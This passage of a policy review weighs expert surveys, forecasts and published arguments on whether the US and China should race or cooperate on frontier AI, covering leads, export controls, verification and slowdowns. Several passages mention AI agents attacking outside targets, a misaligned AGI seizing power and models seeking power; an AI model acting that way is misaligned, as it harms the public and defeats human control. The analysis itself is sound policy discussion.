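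The number of developers also affects whether rivals can reach an agreement, since two or three can bargain much more easily than dozens. The experts were split on how many there will be. About 46% expected only a few actors to be able to build frontier models in 2035, 54% expected dozens, and hardly anybody chose the middle of the scale.

The overall majority for spreading depends heavily on the age of the sample. Of those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older, and only 32% of that group expected concentration. Among respondents aged 35 to 64, the figure works out at about 57%, so a younger sample would probably have produced a majority for concentration. This is a reason not to treat the 54% as the profession's considered view, though it doesn't show which age group is right.

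The sample was also narrow in geography and expertise. Among respondents who gave their location, 84% lived in North America and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. Most respondents (73%) considered themselves familiar with international relations, but only 39% with technical developments in AI. They are therefore better placed to judge whether governments will cooperate than whether frontier models will become cheap enough for dozens of countries to build.

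Some of their pessimism may come from how the two governments have treated other agreements. In December 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former US officials and China specialists. None of the questions covered AI, but one was about the trade deal that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had reached in Busan, South Korea. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3% expected both sides to keep all their commitments and 34% expected neither side to. Just over half expected each side to keep some but fall short on others.

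Trade promises are fairly easy to check, because soybean purchases show up in customs records. It would be harder to tell whether a rival was secretly training a forbidden model, so these specialists would presumably have even less faith in an AI agreement that relied on promises alone. That is as much a reason to include verification in an agreement as a reason not to negotiate one. Despite their distrust, about a third of the specialists expected relations to become more cooperative in 2026, while a third expected more antagonism and the rest expected little change.

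### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel to collect forecasts that can later be checked, which surveys of opinion rarely produce. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly forecasts by 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The institute also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events.

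The panel's experts forecast a higher risk of catastrophe if AI progresses rapidly, which bears on whether slowing down would be worthwhile. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they estimated the chance that, by 2050, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median estimate was 1% if AI progressed slowly and remained a capable assistant, and 5% if it matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to society having less time to adapt when progress is rapid.

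The forecasts show that these experts associate speed with danger. That is a necessary part of the case for a joint slowdown, but it doesn't show that a treaty to slow AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. In the slow scenario, progress might be slow because AI turned out to be hard to improve rather than because governments agreed to wait. A slowdown by agreement might leave dangerous methods widely known, or tempt somebody to cheat.

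The panel also forecast the kind of accident that CFR's respondents thought would bring countries together. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The panel thought that such an event, if it occurred, was as likely as not to happen by 2035. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 31% chance by 2035, the year CFR asked about, so the event that might do most to unify AI governance will probably not happen by then. The panel's definition also includes cyberattacks and military accidents, and an attack that one country blamed on another could easily make an agreement harder to reach.

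The experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Any of the three could do that without a rival's consent. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released, but it is an example of a government restricting AI on its own. A rule that keeps foreigners from using a model may help a country compete at least as much as it improves safety.

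How much time diplomats have depends on when AGI arrives. IST's practitioners gave a median date of 2032 for AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, but for a much stricter standard. That standard requires a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as they do. Most of the panel would also have to agree that AGI had arrived. Some of the 18-year gap must come from the different definitions, and some from differences between the groups.

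Someone who expects AGI in 2032 has more reason to want an agreement now, and less reason to think governments will reach one in time, than someone who expects it in 2050. Short timelines could therefore lead people to hold both views, even if they think governments can eventually cooperate.

### The gap between wanting and expecting

IST did not publish how likely practitioners thought an international agreement was, and CFR did not publish whether its experts wanted common rules. So the contrast between the 61% who favour arms control and the average of 32 for coherence could partly reflect who answered, and also the difference between a treaty on weapons and common rules for all of AI.

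The best evidence of a gap within one group between what experts want and what they expect comes from IST's question about ways to reduce catastrophic AI risk. About three-quarters of practitioners gave testing and evaluating models one of the top two scores for effectiveness, while international coordination came last, with 44%. At least some of the people who favour arms control must doubt that coordination would do much to prevent a catastrophe, but think it is worth trying anyway. However, a low score could mean either that coordination would achieve little even if it happened or that it won't happen, and only the second meaning fits a gap of this kind.

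Experts may also doubt that agreements will happen for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Those who think that nobody could detect cheating might change their minds if inspection improved. Others may doubt their own government more than Beijing. Only 5% of CFR's respondents thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with AI. The Pentagon argued in its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but only 29% of the practitioners in their study put speed first. Better inspection would not be enough where official policy gives speed a higher priority than the people who carry it out do.

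Another possibility is a stag hunt, in which experts in both countries would welcome restraint but expect the other side to refuse it. These surveys can't show whether this is happening, because IST sampled only people in the United States and CFR reached very few in East Asia. Finding out would require candid answers from Chinese officials and strategists to the same questions, including what they think Americans would accept.

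Experts' expectations may also have changed since the surveys closed. Mauro reports that IST stopped collecting answers just before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident became public in July, and CFR had finished a month earlier. If a serious accident makes common rules more likely, as most of CFR's experts believed, some of them might now give a higher estimate.

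## Published arguments for competing

People who want to compete usually argue that winning would make AI safer, either because a developer with a lead has time to be careful or because someone worse would otherwise win. Others think rivalry between companies raises safety standards, or they distrust whatever would replace competition. Hardly anyone argues that haste itself makes AI safer.

### Spending a lead

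Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the first argument in a June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and then to make perhaps a decade of progress in a year or less, during which its developers would have to solve hard safety problems. A developer one or two years ahead of its rivals could give up several months of its lead to work on those problems, but one two months ahead could not. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted the United States to protect its lead over China, above all by making its laboratories much harder to steal from.

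Amodei's 2025 example of a two-year lead, with six months of it spent on safety, follows the same reasoning. By the end of that year, Anthropic was stressing that the lead was fragile. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that Chinese laboratories were staying "right on our heels" partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company asked for tighter export controls because distillation was closing the gap.

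*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, also argues that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slowed by more than that, it argues, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and take the risks that the companies were trying to avoid. If nothing went wrong, those projects could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

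Amodei's own estimate of the time required makes this difficult. He writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But people who measure the American lead by research progress often put it at a few months. A developer that is four months ahead and stops for a year ends up eight months behind, unless its rival slows down too. Distillation might help a little, because a follower that copies the leader has less to copy when the leader slows down, but nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on copying.

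*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the best reply. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the extra time has to come from an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. Lifland accepts that a lead is useful as a fallback if diplomacy fails, and would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, going as slowly as possible without losing.

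Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage is compute rather than a lead in months. The United States has about nine times as much compute as China. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once, as well as more AI workers for the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. A country with a nine-to-one advantage could put a third of its compute into capabilities research and still use three times as much as a rival that used everything it had. If Parrack is right, the United States can slow down for much longer than its lead in months suggests.

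Parrack considers some ways this could fail. China might pool its compute when the United States couldn't. If four American companies shared the country's compute equally, each would have little more than twice China's total, a much less comfortable advantage. Export controls might also fail during a slowdown. Parrack's argument makes a slowdown look less risky for the United States, but it still relies on keeping chips away from China, which Beijing resents.

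These arguments only hold if the leader is willing to use its lead to slow down. A company that is a year ahead of China but two weeks ahead of its American rivals can't safely pause for a month on its own. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, but President Trump has so far been hostile to the idea. Within days of the September essay, he called the push to slow down a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

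Theft could also prevent a leader from using its lead to slow down. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview, that China could steal a superintelligence while AI was rapidly improving itself, and that American laboratories could not then slow down even if they saw their models going badly wrong. He wants them to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Aschenbrenner also worried about theft, but Christiano asks more of the laboratories, because he wants them to stop before their lead is safe rather than after.

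### Who gets there first

A second argument is that even a well-aligned AGI would be dangerous if the wrong people controlled it. Amodei set out a plan based on this argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chains, build powerful AI quickly and deny its adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its opponents would eventually find it better to join than to compete, so the two sides would cooperate only after the coalition had won.

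The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, has a similar premise but says less about democracy. It assumes that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It therefore calls for less regulation, more data centres and exports of American AI to allies. The plan also includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and tests of frontier models for national security risks. But one reader commenting on *The AI Action Plan Has Good Marginal Proposals But Terrible Rhetoric* complained that companies' own safety plans state when they might slow down, while the government's plan does not. That omission matters because the argument that a lead improves safety supports seeking one only if there is a plan for using it.

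Amodei's position changed considerably in two years, except on chips. In early 2025, after China's DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, he wrote that export controls were "more existentially important than they were a week ago", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. In January 2026, he argued that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and that the critical period for powerful AI would probably fall within those years (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was comparing politicians to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

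The September essay gives two reasons for going further. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, and Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

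His main fear about speed has changed more than his view of China. In 2024 he wanted democracies to build quickly and deal with their adversaries from a position of strength. In 2026 he wants them to slow down and seek coordination with authoritarian governments in the meantime, but he still wants to keep the lead and the export controls.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A better model does not by itself produce a fleet of drones, because people still have to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the military units. Bauschard also notices a tension in the September essay, where Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but treats it as an obedient tool of the state that built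 it when he discusses China. If the Chinese government could not control its AI, it would not gain the dominance that Amodei fears, though the loss of control might still harm everybody else.

Amodei can answer that he is describing two different ways for things to go badly. But the two call for different policies, because who has the first AGI matters less as the chance that nobody can control it rises.

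The attempt to win could also start a conflict. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could. A large lead, which its advocates consider a margin of safety, may convince the country behind that this is its last chance to act. Some strategists think the threat of such sabotage could keep the peace.

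### Leaving AI to the careless

A third argument is that AI will be built anyway, so if careful developers hold back, careless ones will build it. Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, uses the same reasoning to argue against Amodei and sides with Trump. In his second essay, Amodei gives two reasons why it matters that careful developers take part. First, whether people can misuse a model, and whether its developers lose control of it, depends on how the developers train, test and safeguard it. Second, well-made AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

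The argument assumes that the others would carry on at much the same speed. Leicht gives this some support in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), saying that if even one major developer defects from a slowdown, "we still face almost as much risk". But Leicht wants the government to write the industry's consensus into law so that nobody can defect.

The argument also assumes that the people making it are the careful ones. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, disagrees. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, quotes Coxon's announcement: "Neither company is acting responsibly." One former employee's view doesn't settle the matter, and Anthropic could be too reckless and still be safer than its rivals. Amodei admits that incidents like OpenAI's,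 though less severe, have happened at Anthropic.

The more serious problem is that every developer can make the argument about every other. If three laboratories each consider themselves the most careful, none will slow down, and at least two are wrong. An outsider can't tell which without the same kind of independent inspection that a verified slowdown would need.

### Racing to be safer

Competition between companies might raise standards directly, which is the aim of Amodei's Race to the Top. He says that recruits reward responsible practices, and that customers and the media sometimes do too. Regulators may later make one company's voluntary practice the minimum for all. Anthropic, for example, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers.

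Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. This is evidence that Anthropic was willing to lose money to be careful, but not that the market rewards care. A less scrupulous company might not accept the same losses.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect on recruitment but sees a possible flaw in it. People who want a job at Anthropic know they have to fit its culture, so they may praise a safety practice they don't much care about, and rival companies may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Mowshowitz's main objection is that by staying ahead, Anthropic pushes others to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to match its safety practices. Mowshowitz believes even the best practices are still woefully inadequate, in which case matching them would not make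 up for the added speed. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can still influence others, though less, so the argument does not require being in front.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the incentives can ever line up. Karpf points out that Amodei's worries did not lead him to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf also rejects the comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to supervisors backed by serious government penalties.

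Competition probably does spread practices that take little effort and are easy to see, such as publishing a risk report. It is much less likely to persuade a company to wait six months, because that company alone would lose ground to its rivals. Amodei seems to accept this in his second essay, where he asks Congress for mandatory testing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules on the overall pace of development. These measures would be unnecessary if a race to the top were strong enough.

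### The dangers of cooperating

Some people prefer competition because they fear what might replace it, such as a cartel. Companies that agree on how fast to develop AI could also use the agreement to protect their profits and keep newcomers out. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University responded to the September essay by pointing out that Anthropic competes with China's open-source models. Antitrust law exists to prevent cartels, though Leicht notes that the president might also be able to use it to stop companies from coordinating on safety.

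Another fear is that cooperation will lead all developers to make the same mistake. If they all follow one standard, a flaw in it affects every model. If a single joint project builds the only AGI, there is no rival system to compare it with. Independent teams can catch each other's errors, although teams in a close race may have little time to look for them.

The most serious fear is of concentrated power. In December 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concluded that Western countries should not merge their AGI projects into one, mainly because a merger would concentrate power, though they considered the question very unclear. Separate projects have some ability to resist or expose each other, whereas whoever controlled a single merged project could command a vast AI workforce that nobody else could match. A government with such a workforce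 might no longer need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who have sometimes stopped rulers by refusing to obey.

This is a good objection to a single project, but it has little force against a hotline, shared incident reports or common safety tests, which all leave the developers separate. A verified slowdown falls in between, because an inspectorate strong enough to stop a training run would have considerable power of its own. Competition doesn't avoid the problem either. If AGI gives the winner lasting dominance, a race also ends with power in very few hands, and the rivals have no say in who holds it. A race may even produce the single project that critics of cooperation fear, since the US government would have a strong reason to pool American compute if China pooled its own.

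SiliconANGLE reports that Amodei, in his January 2026 essay, wanted both laws to stop democracies from abusing AI and "guardrails for everyone", including the actors he hoped to empower. A coalition of democracies would also concentrate a great deal of power, and needs those guardrails as much as a global project does.

### What slowing down costs

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a great many people would die because of a year's delay. He nevertheless favours slowing down, because he thinks progress will still seem fast.

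A rough calculation can compare the lives saved by delaying AI with the lives lost. About 60 million people die each year, and even a very successful AI would prevent only some of those deaths at first. If a year's delay lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million people now alive, on average, and so be worthwhile. If it lowered the chance by a tenth of a point, it would save about 8 million, and the cures from getting AI a year earlier might easily be worth more. The case against slowing down is therefore much stronger if the danger is small or far away, or if waiting would do little to reduce it.

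Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is probably further away than many advocates of a slowdown believe. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly over whether AI could improve itself fast enough to make about ten years of progress in six months, with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed data. Erdil put the chance of this at 10 to 20% over the next three years and thought the evidence did not support a higher estimate. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

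Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. The episode's subtitle, "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake", suggests one reason: a pause may achieve more once the public has seen what AI can do. But this argument is about when to pause and doesn't support racing. Both men thought that society needed a sensible plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it would eventually need a global treaty. A 10 to 20% chance of such a drastic change within three years is also high enough to justify preparing to slow down, even for someone who would not slow down yet.

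### The facts the case depends on

The case for competing depends on three facts that nobody has established.

- **The size of the lead.** A lead has to be long enough to spend, and it has to be a lead in something that matters. As Bauschard points out, America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A slightly better model may be worth little, but a cyberweapon that the other side can't detect or counter could be worth a great deal, even if the advantage lasted only a few months.

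- **The rival's intentions.** China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. That could mean that China would reject any slowdown, or only one that came with export controls and a permanent American lead. Singer thinks the refusal reflects the current state of relations and may change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never agree to a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. If so, an American government that insists on staying ahead may be causing the refusal that it cites as a reason to compete.

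- **The difficulty of alignment.** Amodei believes that people can build AI safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Christiano does not give any current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. If alignment turns out to be easy, a lead isn't needed for safety, and what matters is who wins. If it takes some months of extra work, a lead of a year could make the difference between success and disaster. If it takes many years, no lead that anyone has claimed is long enough.

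## Published arguments for cooperating

Most published arguments for cooperation appeal to self-interest. They are meant to convince whoever is most likely to win a race that it would still be better off not racing. They are strongest if alignment turns out to need many years of work.

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), gives the fullest argument for cooperating. They grant what supporters of a race usually assume, that AGI may arrive soon and that whoever controls it may gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else. These supporters also assume that a rival with that advantage would be a grave threat, and that some rival is racing or soon will be. The two philosophers then argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely, that winning may not bring dominance, and that cooperation offers most of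 the benefits of winning at much less risk.

### What a race could cost the winner

One published argument for cooperating starts from five ways in which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. A misaligned AGI could seize power. People could use an obedient one to dominate others. A country could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI first. Smaller disruptions could pile up until society could no longer recover from them. Or people could voluntarily hand over decisions to AI, one at a time, until they no longer controlled their own institutions. Solving alignment would remove only the first danger. Preventing the others also requires laws, treaties and public debate, which take time that a race does not allow.

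A race would also make safety research less useful. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their work, before the next one replaced it. Much safety research consists of testing models for danger, and a test does little good if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails it.

Supporters of racing can reply that alignment research needs capable models, to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI down also slows safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true, but point out that the reply doesn't address the political dangers. Their calculation assumes that the amount of safety work done each month stays the same, but a race might get more of it done in less time if it attracted enough money and developers spent enough of that money on safety.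 They think competition would push the money towards capabilities instead, which is plausible but not certain.

They discuss three routes to nuclear war. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do so much damage that the victim would threaten nuclear retaliation. Better intelligence could reveal where a country hides its missiles and submarines, making it fear losing them in a first strike. Military AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide whether a warning is real.

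This is the weakest part of the case against racing to AGI in particular, because armies can build most of these systems without AGI. An agreement to slow down frontier models might leave all those systems in place. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that general AI would speed up military research and that a race would leave less time to negotiate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country that merely fears a first strike may be quicker to launch in a crisis.

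That paper shares two authors with the earlier one, so it isn't independent support. It groups the dangers into three kinds: the United States could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of superintelligence. It also gives a reason to expect miscalculation. Governments can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, so two governments might each believe they would win a war.

Rendall and colleagues are more cautious about predicting deliberate attacks to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what looks like harmless research. The danger would be greater if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly, or during a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

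Neither paper estimates how much a race would add to any of these risks. Someone who fears Chinese dominance as much as Amodei does could accept every mechanism the papers describe and still think the added risk is worth taking.

### Whether winning brings dominance

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the size of the gap between two countries' AI capabilities may matter more than the threshold that supporters of a race tend to imagine, beyond which an AI defeats everything weaker. If we numbered levels of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

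One published argument for cooperating is that a wide lead would be hard to keep. Catching up is easier than pushing the frontier, partly because of distillation, and a rival can also steal a model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where the top level would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A desperate rival could also sabotage or bomb data centres.

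One objection is that AI might improve itself so fast that a lead of a few months would become a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage. That risk makes the advantage more dangerous to pursue but doesn't rule out a country gaining it, and they say their points are inconclusive.

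This step also weakens their first one, because if winning doesn't bring dominance, there is less danger of a small group using AGI to rule everybody else. The danger of war remains, since it depends on what governments believe about AGI, right or wrong.

Rendall and colleagues make a related criticism of Aschenbrenner, who wanted the United States to win first and then supervise an international safety regime. They argue that this would work only if China held back from attacking while it fell behind, and if the American government cared about safety once it had won. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. An American monopoly might even help a would-be dictator in the United States.

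### How much mutual restraint is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise their argument by giving each outcome a score for one country, and changing the scores as they go.

| Outcome for one country | The case for racing | After counting the risks | After doubting dominance | After counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
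| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the original scores, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the situation is a prisoner's dilemma. It remains one after they count the risks. After also casting doubt on dominance, they say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a narrow sense. Racing now scores the same as restraint if the rival holds back and still scores higher if the rival races, so a cautious government would race. Only the last change, which raises the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, turns the situation into a stag hunt.

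The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the value of cooperation. They justify the higher score by arguing that countries could agree on enforceable safety rules, so that careful developers would no longer lose out to reckless ones. Countries could also work together on alignment, on preventing misuse and on helping society adapt. Cooperation would probably reduce the chance of war, unlike racing or threatening a rival.

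But they decline to assess how likely such cooperation is. They note that the superpowers cooperated to some extent during the Cold War. They also say that checking and enforcing an agreement would make it more likely to work, but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They say that no government is in that position and that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

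Taken literally, the final scores favour restraint if the chance of the rival also holding back is above one in three. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores is meaningful, and the threshold depends on their size. If a government scored being left behind at minus 20 instead of 0, because it expected to live under a hostile power for ever, it would need to be more than 90% sure that its rival would hold back. But if a race would probably end in human extinction, both sides racing could be worse than being left behind, and holding back would then be better even if the rival raced. People who disagree about cooperation often disagree about which of these two disasters is worse and more likely.

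### Safety research as a shared good

Rendall and colleagues conclude that any country that finds a way to align AI should give it to the others, even without an agreement, because nobody gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research in the same way would make it more likely that whoever reaches superintelligence first knows how to control it, and would not require anyone to trust a rival's promises.

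The comparison is imperfect, because a lock on a missile does not make the missile more powerful, whereas making an AI reliably do what its owner wants also makes it more useful, both for work and as a weapon. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots good enough to sell. An American official could reasonably worry that giving China better alignment methods would also give it more useful AI.

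*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines which topics avoid this problem. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether joint work in each area might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side an opportunity to do harm. Research on verification and on shared protocols seemed suitable to them. Verification is a natural choice because one of its main aims is to let an inspector confirm that a developer is complying while learning as little else as possible. Tests for dangerous capabilities look harder to share, because a good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen may contain information that a weapon-maker would want.

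Others have suggested places to start. Jia and Wang (2026), in *Governing AI before it governs us*, propose technical safety standards, which they call "the lowest common denominator among states". Wong (2026), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, proposes in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* that the two countries form a joint committee to keep an up-to-date list of signs that a model seeks power or acts against people. Wong also wants the two governments to track dangerous AI agents built by terrorists and other third parties. The list would be harder to agree on, because developers would have to reveal alarming behaviour in models they keep secret.

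Cooperation of this kind has lasted through very poor US–China relations. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and security since 2019 and have produced a shared glossary. They had met 14 times by June 2026, when Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a volume of essays from the Tsinghua side. In the China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li attributes the survival of such cooperation to private funding and to risks that both countries share.

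Li also concedes that the research rarely reaches policymakers, and that Western researchers can't always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view. The dialogue may have survived partly because it does not bind anyone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about testing applies here too, because a country in a close race may learn from a shared test that its model is dangerous and release it anyway. Exchanging research is easy, but most of its value depends on someone being able to slow development down.

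### Whether there is a race to win

Some experts think supporters of racing misdescribe the situation. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, distinguished talk of a race from the race itself and warned that the talk alone could do harm, by encouraging developers to cut corners and making it harder for countries to discuss safety. They wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encouraged collaboration.

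Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The paper examined China's public statements and the available evidence on its investment, and found that neither suggested China was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote its claim that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They think some of these actors believe the story while others may be exaggerating, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that benefit from it.

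The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) records similar doubts among American specialists. In September 2025 the federation gathered about 80 people at the US Capitol with the Future of Life Institute. Panellists thought that AGI had a limited role in China's strategy, which emphasises using AI in manufacturing, healthcare and other existing industries. They also thought that competition between companies was driving the race more than competition between governments. The meeting's rules kept speakers anonymous, so readers can't tell who said this or how many agreed. If they were right, a treaty between Washington and Beijing would leave much of the race unchecked unless it also restrained competition among American companies.

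Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), give a different reason to care less about being first. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. A country with slightly worse models could then do better than one with better models whose hospitals and factories were slow to use them. This weakens the case for racing, but also makes a treaty to slow development less urgent. They consider making society more resilient the most neglected defence. Their view fits AI laboratories less well than hospitals, because a laboratory can use a new model in its own research almost at once. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence.

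Plenty of evidence shows that both governments are competing. The US action plan is called *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

China's leaders use less dramatic language, but Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Qi Haotian writes in the Tsinghua volume that both countries are investing heavily in military AI and that neither is likely to make concessions unilaterally. Zhou (2026) writes in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance") that governments and companies everywhere are pouring resources into a fierce contest. Zhou notes with evident pride that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July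 2026, placed fourth among 189 in an independent evaluation.

These observations are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a race from other kinds of competition. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a contest a race only if it has a finish line, and say there is no such thing as a GDP race. China can compete hard for markets, factories and weapons without believing that the first country to reach AGI wins for good. Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai says that China's strategic documents do not use the concept of AGI, and that its policy is to spread AI through the economy instead of betting everything on the best model. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship some advanced chips to China.

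This description of China's position fits the public evidence best, but that evidence is limited. Governments don't publish their most sensitive plans, and attendees at the Capitol meeting were told that Chinese leaders were paying more attention to advanced AI. China might also start racing because it believes the United States already is. Toning down the rhetoric could reduce that danger, though probably not by much if export controls and military spending still gave Beijing reason to believe it.

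### What Chinese experts argue

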